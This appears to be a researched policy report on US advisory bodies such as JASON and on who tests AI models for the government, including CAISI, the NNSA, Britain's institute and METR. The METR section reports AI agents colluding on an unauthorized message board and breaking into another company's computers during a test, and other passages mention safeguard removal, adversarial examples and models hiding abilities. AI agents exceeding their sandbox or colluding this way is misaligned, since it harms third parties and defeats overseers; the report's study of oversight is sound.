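The Department of War's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board Charter* allows up to 40 members, whom only the secretary or deputy secretary can appoint. Members serve terms of one to four years, which the Pentagon must renew annually. The board works on written assignments from those two officials or from the head of the Research and Engineering office, which dropped JASON. That office also supports the board, supplies a first list of candidates and receives the board's advice before it goes to the secretary. A Pentagon employee approves every agenda. The board's estimated cost is $7.1 million a year, close to what JASON cost in 2019.

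By late May 2026 Hegseth had approved 33 members, whom the Department of War named. The chair is Milan Nikolich, a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory researcher and former senior Pentagon research official, according to the laboratory. The members include Christopher Miller, who made the appointments that Austin undid five years earlier, and Michael Anastasio, the former Los Alamos director who responded to JASON's 2009 warhead study. Eight members are listed with retired military ranks.

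The members are experienced, and the charter tells them to use their own judgment, but they owe their seats to the official they advise. The head of the Research and Engineering office closed the board's meeting that May because the discussions were classified, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). The meeting was about whether to change the administrative status of a missile test site in the Pacific, which Congress had told the Pentagon to study.

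### How much of this happens in public?

| Body | Legal basis | Who chose the members | Who paid | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's Science Advisory Committee | The president's own authority | The president | The White House | Nixon abolished it in 1973 |
| Office of Technology Assessment | A 1972 law, still in force | A board of 12 members of Congress supervised a permanent staff | Congress | Congress cut off its money in 1995 |
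| Naval Research Advisory Committee | A 1946 law, and later the charter of a Navy panel | The secretary of the Navy | The Navy | The Navy abolished it with its parent panel in 2019 |
| Defense Science Board and Defense Innovation Board | Pentagon charters | The secretary of defense | The Pentagon | Dismissals in 2021 and 2025, then a merger in 2026 |
| JASON | A contract with MITRE, backed since December 2019 by a law | JASON | The agencies that ordered studies | The contract lapsed in 2019, and the NNSA and Congress revived the group |

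Defunding is the most public of these methods when Congress pays the adviser directly, because both houses have to vote. Supporters of the Office of Technology Assessment had months to argue for keeping the office, but they lost.

Advisory bodies can also be abolished with much less publicity. Nixon could close the science office only if Congress did not object, but he could dismiss the committee on his own. An agency that ends a formal advisory committee publishes a notice in the Federal Register, but the Navy's notice gave no reason and only a weekend's warning. Mergers are also documented, because the new body needs a charter. They put more advice at risk from a single decision, as happened with the Navy's technologists after they became a subcommittee.

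Officials can replace a board's members without a vote and say that nothing has closed, because the board still exists. Even a law that guarantees a board's existence may not prevent this. The National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, has existed by law since 1950, but the Trump administration removed all 22 of its members in 2026. The White House cited *Arthrex*, a Supreme Court decision about how officials must be appointed. H. Jefferson Powell, a constitutional scholar at Duke University, told The California Tech that there was "a puzzling disconnect" in this reasoning, because even if the members' appointments were legally defective, firing them did not fix the appointment process (*All 22 National Science Board Members Removed*, 2026).

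A lapsed contract is the least visible ending. In JASON's case it took only a letter to MITRE.

Austin could not have emptied JASON the way he emptied the Pentagon's boards, because he had no appointments to revoke. His 2021 order covered even the advisers to the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, whom those agencies' own directors had appointed, but it did not list JASON. JASON's members also remained a group after their contract ran out, so another agency could hire them. No agency could have hired Nixon's committee, which existed only because a president wanted it.

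### The case for closing boards

Officials who close boards often have a reasonable argument. Five of the 42 panels on Austin's list had no members or had finished their work. One of them, the Table Rock Lake Oversight Committee, had completed its mission, but a law required it to exist, so the army was told to request an "administrative" suspension. Another legally required panel, on industrial security, had never had any members.

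A defense secretary may also have good reason to remove a board member. In December 2022, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin about reports that Eric Schmidt had used his seat on the Defense Innovation Board to further his personal financial interests. Warren (2022) warned that weak oversight could give board members an unfair advantage in winning government contracts. These were allegations, but if they were true, a secretary who could never remove an adviser would struggle to address them.

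Permanence can also make advisers careless, though they may still correct themselves if they are willing. Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863, and no agency can close it. By the early 1970s it had nearly a thousand advisory committees, including an industry-dominated panel on dog nutrition, and had issued a misleading report on damage from sonic booms. It responded in 1971 by creating an internal committee to review controversial reports. Primack and von Hippel credit that committee with substantial improvements.

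When officials defend closing boards as housekeeping, the weakness is usually in how they carried it out. Austin asked each board's sponsors to make a business case for keeping it, a sensible way to find the useless ones, but he dismissed most of the members before reading the cases and suspended the boards in the meantime. GovConWire reported that the Army Science Board was among the first 16 to return. Air & Space Forces Magazine later found that up to a dozen others, including the Defense Innovation Board, were still waiting. The Navy closed its committee without naming anyone to take over the work.

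An expiry date is a gentler way to force a decision about whether to keep an adviser. The merged board's charter expires in February 2028 unless the Pentagon renews it, so someone will have to decide whether the advice is worth $7 million a year. JASON's contract comes up for renewal about every five years, which forces the same decision, but this works only if JASON's other customers hear in time to make their case.

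## Who advises the US government on AI safety now, and how independent are they?

Most of the US government's expert advice on AI safety comes from its own employees. The main testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department. The National Nuclear Security Administration tests what information AI models can provide about nuclear weapons. Outside the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups such as METR also test models, if the companies that make them allow it.

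CAISI has little protection from the officials above it. Between April and November 2026 it lost two directors, stopped most of its public reporting and began answering informally to the White House. The evidence for these changes is fairly good, but no public evidence shows that anyone altered a finding.

### From safety institute to CAISI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, but NIST kept the institute. That June, NIST (2025) slides described the commerce secretary's plan to turn it into CAISI. By October 2026, the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI),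 because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". NIST's website still uses the name CAISI for some of the center's work.

The mission changed too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from safety, such as building human values into models, to security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is industry's main government contact for testing. It leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and looks for hidden backdoors in foreign models. It also represents the United States abroad in opposing regulation that the US government considers burdensome. In March 2026, NIST (2026) slides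 put the spread of AI through the American economy first among its focus areas.

CAISI's narrower mission does not make its tests worse. Whether a model can help someone break into a computer is a serious question, and probably easier to answer than whether the model shares human values. But CAISI now has to both promote American AI and look for its faults, and a report that an American model was dangerous could hurt the exports it is supposed to encourage.

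### Money and legal basis

Congress has not established CAISI by law. Representative Jay Obernolte has sponsored a bill to do so and thinks the center probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The latest NIST appropriation included $10 million for CAISI, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement, according to a letter from House members, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

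This is close to what the government spends each year on JASON. But JASON's members meet for a few weeks in summer, while CAISI has to test new models whenever companies produce them.

The administration has asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal year 2027, according to budget slides from NIST (2026). The stated reason is to speed up innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI, which again makes CAISI partly a promoter of the industry it tests.

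No law establishes CAISI, so it depends on officials for much more than money. They can rename it, rewrite its mission or move its staff without a vote in Congress. JASON at least has section 222, the 2019 provision that directs the Pentagon to keep using it.

### Three leaders in a year

In April 2026 the government hired Collin Burns to direct CAISI. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and was reportedly pushed out after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Chris Fall took over and resigned within a few months. The head of NIST has also been acting director of CAISI since then.

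ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, relied on two anonymous former officials to report that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to answer informally to one of its offices. This fits an earlier report in The Information, summarized in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal.

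A White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made. Being closer is an advantage. Nixon's science committee lost much of its influence because the White House stopped listening to it, and an office of CAISI's size could easily be ignored inside Commerce. Some people also think the move could bring it more money. But an official who works alongside the president's advisers will find it harder to deliver a result that embarrasses them.

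When CAISI renegotiated its agreements with AI companies in the spring, NIST said that the new terms reflected directives from the commerce secretary. The Associated Press calls CAISI "an independent division" of the Commerce Department, which is too generous if it means that Commerce left CAISI alone.

### What CAISI tests and what it publishes

CAISI relies on AI companies to give it access to their models. The Safety Institute made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

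Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This lets CAISI test for dangerous capabilities that the safeguards would hide, since a model that refuses to explain how to attack a power station may still be able to if someone gets around the refusal. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow some of the work to take place on classified systems.

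Government testers can therefore see more than almost any outsider, but the public sees very little of what they find. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public reports on the tests. CAISI has published some evaluations, including studies of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026.

In June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, officials worried that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House in the *CAISI Letter* (2026) to let the center publish as much as possible. He argued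 that open findings help American researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

CAISI made at least one exception to its pause in publishing research, although by November the Associated Press was reporting that it had stopped publishing. The center's web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, a week after the Journal's story.

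A detailed account of which attacks a model can carry out may help attackers, especially before software companies have fixed the flaws. That risk would justify removing details or delaying a report, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the general result. It also applies to Chinese models, particularly those that anyone can download. If CAISI keeps publishing on Chinese models while holding back its work on American ones, readers will get a distorted picture even if every report is accurate.

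### The move to classified testing

The June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave an important part of AI testing to the security agencies. Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department, through NIST, is one of several bodies to be consulted.

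Companies can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process as a licensing system. The White House finished the details in August but had not made them public by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Participation is voluntary, but companies have reason to think carefully before refusing. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes a sudden federal ban that June on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A company that submits a model for testing cannot be sure that the government will only advise on it.

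The NSA probably understands cyberattacks better than anyone at NIST, so there is a sensible case for its role. But it also carries out its own cyber operations, so it may see a model that is very good at breaking into computers as both a danger to the public and a useful tool. Outsiders will have no way of telling which consideration influenced its advice more.

Three days later Trump signed the *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on the use of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies. He did not address it to the Commerce Department. The memorandum requires officials to start work within 120 days on an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside the government. It does not specify who would choose or pay these experts, or whether they could publish anything.

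### What AI models know about nuclear weapons

An AI company can't easily find out whether its model gives dangerous nuclear advice, because much of the knowledge needed to judge whether the advice would work is secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has that knowledge and oversees the laboratories that design nuclear warheads.

In April 2024 the NNSA began trying to get sensitive nuclear information out of Claude on a top-secret computer system. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used such an advanced model in a top-secret setting, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). That October, President Biden made the NNSA the lead agency for testing AI models for nuclear and radiological risk, as the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024)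 announced.

After about a year of these tests, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon rather than a subject such as nuclear medicine. It kept the list's secrecy level low enough for Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. Anthropic could not show the NNSA its customers' conversations, and the NNSA could not share everything it knew, so the two sides invented hundreds of test conversations from examples the NNSA supplied. The NNSA then checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels.

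Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful conversations, flagged no harmless ones, and was right 96.2 percent of the time overall. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were harmful, a far higher share than in ordinary use. Suppose that one real conversation in 10,000 is harmful and that the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. It would then raise about ten false alarms for each harmful conversation it caught, and a test with a few hundred examples would probably miss an error rate that low. Anthropic did find false alarms in practice. The classifier flagged people discussing news from the Middle East, and the company needed another system to review flagged conversations in groups and clear them.

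Anthropic deserves credit for reporting that. It published how well the filter worked, but did not publish how much nuclear information the NNSA's experts got out of Claude. The NNSA and Anthropic decide how much of this the public learns, and neither has an obvious reason to publish a bad result.

The NNSA is also a customer of the AI industry. NNSA (2025) announced in August that Los Alamos was running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reported that one use for the machine is research on the aging of plutonium. Future JASON studies may therefore have to examine work that relied on an AI company's product. The agency has also asked AI developers for ideas, including on its goal of developing nuclear weapons faster. These ties give the agency a reason to stay on good terms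 with the developers, though they don't prevent its experts from testing a model honestly.

The legal support for the testing has weakened. Trump's June memorandum canceled the Biden memorandum that had made the NNSA the lead tester. The NNSA can presumably continue under its general powers, and a classified annex may give it new instructions. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a House bill that would direct the agency to set up a nuclear evaluation program for AI (ExchangeMonitor, 2026). Like CAISI, the program would be harder to cancel if Congress wrote it into law.

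### Britain's institute and the private evaluators

The British government founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. Going by the Associated Press's comparison, its budget is about eight times CAISI's, or roughly $80 million a year. It was still publishing in October 2026, when *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reported on its new technical guidance about gaps in how developers test advanced models.

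The institute answers to ministers, who have changed its name and can also change its mission. Its main advantage for Americans is that the White House cannot fire its director or pause its reports. However, it needs the cooperation of American companies, which own many of the models it most needs to examine.

METR, a nonprofit in California, is independent of both governments. It studies what AI models can do by themselves and whether they might escape human control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking part in a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorized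 message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

METR published this even though it was embarrassing for OpenAI. But METR could investigate only because OpenAI gave it access. JASON has a similar problem when officials choose which classified evidence to show it, although a JASON sponsor has at least asked a question and paid for an answer. An AI company that dislikes METR's reports can stop giving it access.

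The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on the companies' own tests or on outside evaluators whom the companies select. This overlooks the government's tests, but the public can read few of those. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators, so that a company could not choose a lenient one.

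The five parts of JASON's independence work out differently for each of these bodies:

| | Members or staff | Income | Questions | Findings | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | The administration | Congress and the administration | The administration, within its agreements with companies | CAISI's staff, as far as anyone has shown | The administration |
| NNSA and its laboratories | The NNSA and the contractors that run the laboratories | Congress, through the NNSA | The NNSA, if a company supplies the model | The NNSA's experts | The NNSA, with companies releasing some results |
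| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | The British government | The institute and its ministry | The institute's staff | The institute and its ministry |
| METR | METR | Mostly donors | METR, if a company gives it access | METR | METR, within any terms it accepted for access |

METR comes closest to JASON because it chooses its own people and does not depend on government money, but it is also the only one of these groups that no government has to consult. Agencies across the government can use CAISI's work, but the administration controls who works there, what it studies and what it publishes.

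Access to evidence matters as much as any of the five parts. JASON usually studies things the government owns or is paying for, so the sponsor can hand over the evidence. AI companies own their models, so even a perfectly independent government adviser would need the companies' permission to study them, or a law requiring the companies to cooperate.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how hard the government can press a company that sets conditions. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Claude was the first of the most advanced AI models to operate on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each in July 2025.

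Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission to use the companies' models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack targets without human involvement. On February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

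Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, interpreted the designation much more narrowly. According to CBS News, he said it affected only the use of Claude in work directly linked to Pentagon contracts, and that the vast majority of customers would notice no difference.

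The dispute soon spread beyond the Pentagon. The government's central purchasing agency removed Anthropic from its main purchasing list, according to the law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*. The Energy Department, which had been testing Claude for nuclear risks, began reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of Claude, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. The dispute over how the military could use Claude therefore put a safety program in doubt, although nobody involved had complained about that program.

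The Pentagon had a serious argument that a company should not decide in the middle of a war which missions the military may use its software for, since elected governments are supposed to decide how to fight. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that Hegseth told Congress that Anthropic's restrictions created security risks and that no less intrusive remedy was reasonably available. The last claim is the hardest to accept, because the Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic and used the three competitors with which it already had agreements. Switching would have taken time, but Hegseth's own order allowed six months for it.

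Anthropic sued, and the courts have disagreed with each other. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

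Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before taking any formal steps, and that the ruling would let any administration punish a contractor that fell out of favor. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

Trump's June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. It requires the security agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or change it significantly without their approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) connects this with the Anthropic dispute, which seems right. But agencies can make exceptions of up to a year, including for testing, so the NNSA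 could in principle keep examining a banned company's models.

This dispute is weak evidence about how the government treats unwelcome findings, because Anthropic was involved as a vendor rather than as an adviser like JASON. When JASON reports that a weapon will not work, the Pentagon can still build it. Anthropic wanted to bar the Pentagon from two uses of its product, and even an official who welcomes blunt advice might reasonably object to that.

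When JASON refused DARPA's demand in 2002, DARPA canceled its contract but did nothing worse. The Pentagon went further when Anthropic refused it, trying to keep other companies from dealing with Anthropic. AI companies employ many of the people who understand these models best, and every tester depends on the companies for access. If the companies conclude that disagreeing with the government is dangerous, they may tell it less, though there is no direct evidence yet that this has happened.

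### Has anyone changed the findings?

The best-documented changes at CAISI are to its mission, name and leadership. NIST's own pages record the new mission, and nobody disputes that the directors left. The evidence for the pause in publication and the informal reporting line to the White House comes mainly from anonymous sources, but several news organizations have reported both. A senator has also written to the White House about the pause, and the center lists few recent publications, which is consistent with a pause.

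Critics told the Associated Press that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Officials have arguably begun muting them by holding back reports, but no draft, email or staff statement has emerged to suggest that they have altered any findings.

The explanation that the pause was meant to protect American companies also has a problem. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, and Anthropic, which has one of the most closely watched models, has been fighting the administration in court. Fear of helping hackers explains the pause at least as well, although it does not explain the exception for a Chinese model.

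Secrecy makes the charge hard to test. If CAISI were still publishing, outsiders could compare its results with those of METR or the British institute on the same model and see whether the American reports were consistently more lenient. Congress could make that comparison in private by asking for the unpublished evaluations. Its members began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

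## Would a group built like JASON work for AI safety?

A group built like JASON could do part of the job. Academics with security clearances could review the government's secret AI projects and check whether the methods for testing AI models are sound. But they could not keep up with every new model, and they would see little of what AI companies know unless the companies or Congress gave them access. Independence also would not guarantee good judgment. JASON's members were independent of the Pentagon in 2017 and still misjudged where AI was heading.

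### The 2017 reports

In 2016 the Pentagon's research and engineering office asked JASON about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can. The office was evidently interested in building one, since its assignment described AGI as necessary for robots that could cope with unfamiliar surroundings. The office asked whether researchers had made the breakthroughs AGI would require, and whether anyone could verify that such machines would do what people wanted.

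JASON's members heard 17 briefings that June and July, all unclassified. The sponsor's staff arranged the speakers, and only one, Peter Norvig of Google, came from a company. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, one of the best-known computer scientists to take the dangers of AGI seriously, also spoke, so JASON had access to that view.

JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) was discouraging about AGI. The members saw a revolution in deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on huge numbers of examples, but "no present signs" of one in AGI. Part of their argument came from the history of games. In 1997 the New York Times had written that a computer beating a human champion at Go would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing. Google's AlphaGo beat a champion in 2016 by combining neural networks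 with a massive search through possible moves, but JASON saw no breakthrough in general thinking. They concluded that deep learning might affect AGI only modestly, and advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI research small and put more into AI that helps people do their jobs.

They spent much less time on whether AI could threaten humanity. They wrote that claims of such a threat seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. They cited no survey for this and relied on a panel of prominent AI researchers, which had found no imminent threat.

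Motherboard's headline, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, was stronger than what JASON had said, but the experts in the article mostly shared JASON's view. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute to work on existential risks, agreed that AI was unlikely to pose one in the near term, but he worried about autonomous weapons. Another expert thought AGI was impossible. In its summary of the study, the Federation of American Scientists suggested that sentient machines might always be fiction.

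JASON was much more worried about reliability. It wrote that deep learning was weak on what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability. In one of its examples, a network correctly identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. After researchers added a faint pattern that looked like random noise, the picture still looked like a panda to a person, but the network labeled it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

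A simplified network shows why such a small change can matter. Suppose the network calculates its score for "gibbon" by multiplying each number in the image by a weight and adding the results. If someone shifts every number by a small amount ε, always in the direction that raises the score, the score goes up by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

where the w's are the weights and n is how many numbers the image contains. A color picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers, so shifts that are too small to see can together produce a large change.

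JASON concluded that networks of this size will always misclassify some inputs, and that nobody can know how they will respond to every input. Two networks trained differently for the same job will probably disagree on unusual cases. The members thought these flaws might be acceptable in some commercial products but probably not in military ones. They suggested putting networks inside larger systems where conventional software supervises them, and urged the Pentagon to help turn AI into an engineering discipline.

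JASON's other AI study that year was for the Department of Health and Human Services. According to *Hype to Reality*, from the department's health technology office (ONC), the sponsor asked what AI could do for health care within ten years. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) quoted JASON's finding that AI was starting to play a growing part in "transformative changes" in medicine, and its hope that people might one day use a phone to check their own cancer or heart disease markers every week. JASON also saw dangers, which Muoio lists in *Policy advisory group highlights benefits, challenges of AI-driven mobile health* as privacy threats, badly managed data, unequal access, and people spreading misinformation for personal gain.

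### What JASON got wrong

JASON's judgment about general AI is out of date. By 2026, mainly because of deep learning, a single model could write software, prove theorems and work for hours on a task with little help. AI agents had also broken into another company's computers during a test. Whether this counts as AGI is debatable, but these systems are much more general than the specialized ones JASON expected.

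The 2017 report describes how to train a network to predict the next word in a sentence, the basic training method behind today's language models. JASON mentioned it only briefly, as a way to translate text or answer questions. Five months after the report's date, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that most of those models use.

JASON was probably right that there were few signs of AGI at the time. But it wrongly treated this as a reason not to take the longer-term danger seriously, even though its own report contained grounds for caution. The members wrote that deep learning's successes had been unforeseen. They also saw no clear line between what computers could already do with a photograph and what seemed to need general intelligence. They noted that a computer could not yet discuss whether a passer-by would tip a street musician, but might be able to with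 enough data.

Their optimism was also inconsistent. The summary says policy was holding back self-driving cars more than technology was, but a later chapter says the cars were only just becoming acceptable in benign conditions.

The warnings about reliability have held up much better. In its guide to testing AI systems, the Department of Defense (2025) told testers to get involved early and keep evaluating, because developers continually change the models. The New Lines Institute (2026) argued in March that models' test scores had improved without any guarantee that the models would perform reliably. JASON was also right that cutting-edge research would increasingly need large organizations with a lot of data and computing power. In 2016, engineers could still train a typical network within two weeks on 8 to 16 graphics processors, which a university could afford.

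The Pentagon office had shown an interest in AGI, and JASON told it not to spend much on the subject, so pressure from the sponsor does not explain JASON's mistake. An independent adviser should speak up when it thinks a client is too enthusiastic, but the advice looks wrong in hindsight. Many of the academics JASON consulted held the same opinion, and a better contract would not have changed that. It might have helped to publish a dissent or to assign a few members to argue the other side.

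JASON has worked on AI since then, but little of the work is public. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben et al., 2023), the NNSA's plan for using AI on nuclear weapons, thanks the members of a "2023 JASON AI Letter Study" for comments. The study does not appear to be public, so it is hard to tell whether JASON has changed its mind.

### The argument for copying JASON

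Some AI systems are secret, so only people with clearances can review them. The argument for a group like JASON is that if those reviewers also have outside incomes and pick their own colleagues, as Jasons do, they can tell a sponsor that its favorite project will not work.

Some AI safety work requires security clearances, and the need for them is probably growing. Ahrens and colleagues proposed extending general AI models with classified data about nuclear weapons, partly to help engineers find the causes of defects. Uncleared academics could not examine such a model, and the laboratories that built it should not be the only ones to evaluate it. Government secrets matter even for commercial models. Salem (2025) reported in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* that Anthropic needed the NNSA's help to build a tool that detects dangerous nuclear questions.

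But a clearance gives access to the government's secrets, not to a company's. The most important evidence about a commercial model includes its training data, internal test results and unreleased versions. JASON could manage in 2016 with one speaker from industry because universities still did much of the leading research. A similar study today would need most of its evidence from companies, and a company that expects a bad report has a reason to refuse.

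The government has some leverage as a customer. It could make access for outside reviewers a condition of buying a model, which would cover the versions the government uses but not necessarily those the company keeps for itself. To review those, outsiders would need either voluntary agreements like the ones CAISI has signed or a law requiring access. A law would be better for independence, because reviewers who depend on a company's invitation have to consider whether they will be invited back.

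### Can AI experts afford to be independent?

JASON's members could defy DARPA in 2002 because universities paid their salaries. Companies that sell advanced AI employ many of the people who understand it best, and many of those employees own shares. An adviser with $2 million of stock in an AI company would lose $20,000 if a report they helped write lowered the share price by 1 percent. That is more than half of what a Jason could earn in a six-week summer at the 2019 rate. Excluding everyone with such a stake would be simple, but the group would lose people who know how companies build and test their models.

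Professors can have this problem too. A university researcher may rely on a company for computing power, research money or access to a model, and may hope to work there later. JASON had a similar weakness in nuclear weapons work because of Sidney Drell's laboratory, but the incentive is stronger in AI because industry pays many times a professor's salary.

This makes recruiting harder but not impossible. A group of 70 doesn't need most of the field, and some good researchers prefer universities or have already left industry. The group could also take evidence from company employees without letting them write the conclusions.

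The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offers another compromise. Its main committee would exclude anyone with direct ties to industry or government, but each working group of 15 to 20 people could include up to three experts with industry ties. The limit seems sensible, though a rule about "direct ties" also needs to cover shares and job offers.

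### Who should choose the members?

Letting members choose their successors would protect an AI group from its sponsor, as it has protected JASON. It would also give the founders a lot of influence. AI researchers disagree about whether advanced AI could escape human control, and people tend to recruit colleagues whose judgment they trust. A group founded by skeptics, or by people who expect a catastrophe, might keep that view for decades. Physicists have political biases too, but opponents can more easily check their calculations.

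Long membership could make this worse. *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (Kemp, Prince and colleagues, 2024), a set of slides about a JASON study, lists a "retained history of problems and solutions" as the benefit of the group's very long appointments. That history is valuable for work on plutonium, which ages over decades. But an AI expert who joined in 2016 might have spent the next few years defending the judgments of 2017. An AI group could keep control over its membership but limit members to terms of, say, five years, and recruit some people because they disagree with the majority.

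### Speed and first principles

JASON takes months to finish a report. Its members heard the last briefing for their AI report on July 6, 2016, and the report is dated January 2017. *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) took from the summer of 2023 to March 2024. Under the June 2026 executive order, the government gets early access to a powerful model for at most 30 days. A group that met every summer, as JASON does in La Jolla, would miss most of those periods, and the company might already have replaced the model by the time the group reported its findings.

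Full-time testers such as CAISI's staff are much better placed to do that work. A summer group could instead review their methods, asking, for example, whether a test would detect a model that hides its abilities, or whether a few hundred sample conversations are enough to measure a rare error. These questions change more slowly. JASON's chapter on reliability outlasted its forecast because the chapter was about how deep networks work in general, while the forecast depended on what the latest systems could do.

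AI safety also has fewer first principles to work from. JASON's scientists had a formula for fallout in 1967, but nobody has one for the chance that an AI model will deceive its users. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), summarizing a discussion among experts, said AI's impacts are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change.

Such a group could still give useful advice. The panda example rests on mathematics and an experiment that others can repeat, and "nobody can currently verify this" is a valuable finding when an agency is about to buy a system. But the group would have to say which of its conclusions are measurements and which are opinions. In 2017 JASON described one list, of research areas it did not expect to leap forward, as its "collective (if subjective) judgment," but it added no such label to its remark about existential threats.

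### Inside or outside the government's secrets?

A group inside the security state gets clearances, classified evidence and the attention of officials. After the 2017 report, a Pentagon spokesperson told Motherboard the department read all of JASON's reports and considered them carefully when deciding what research to fund. That statement is partly courtesy, but Aftergood also told the site that the reports were often influential. An outside group can publish what it likes, but it may have to guess what a secret system does.

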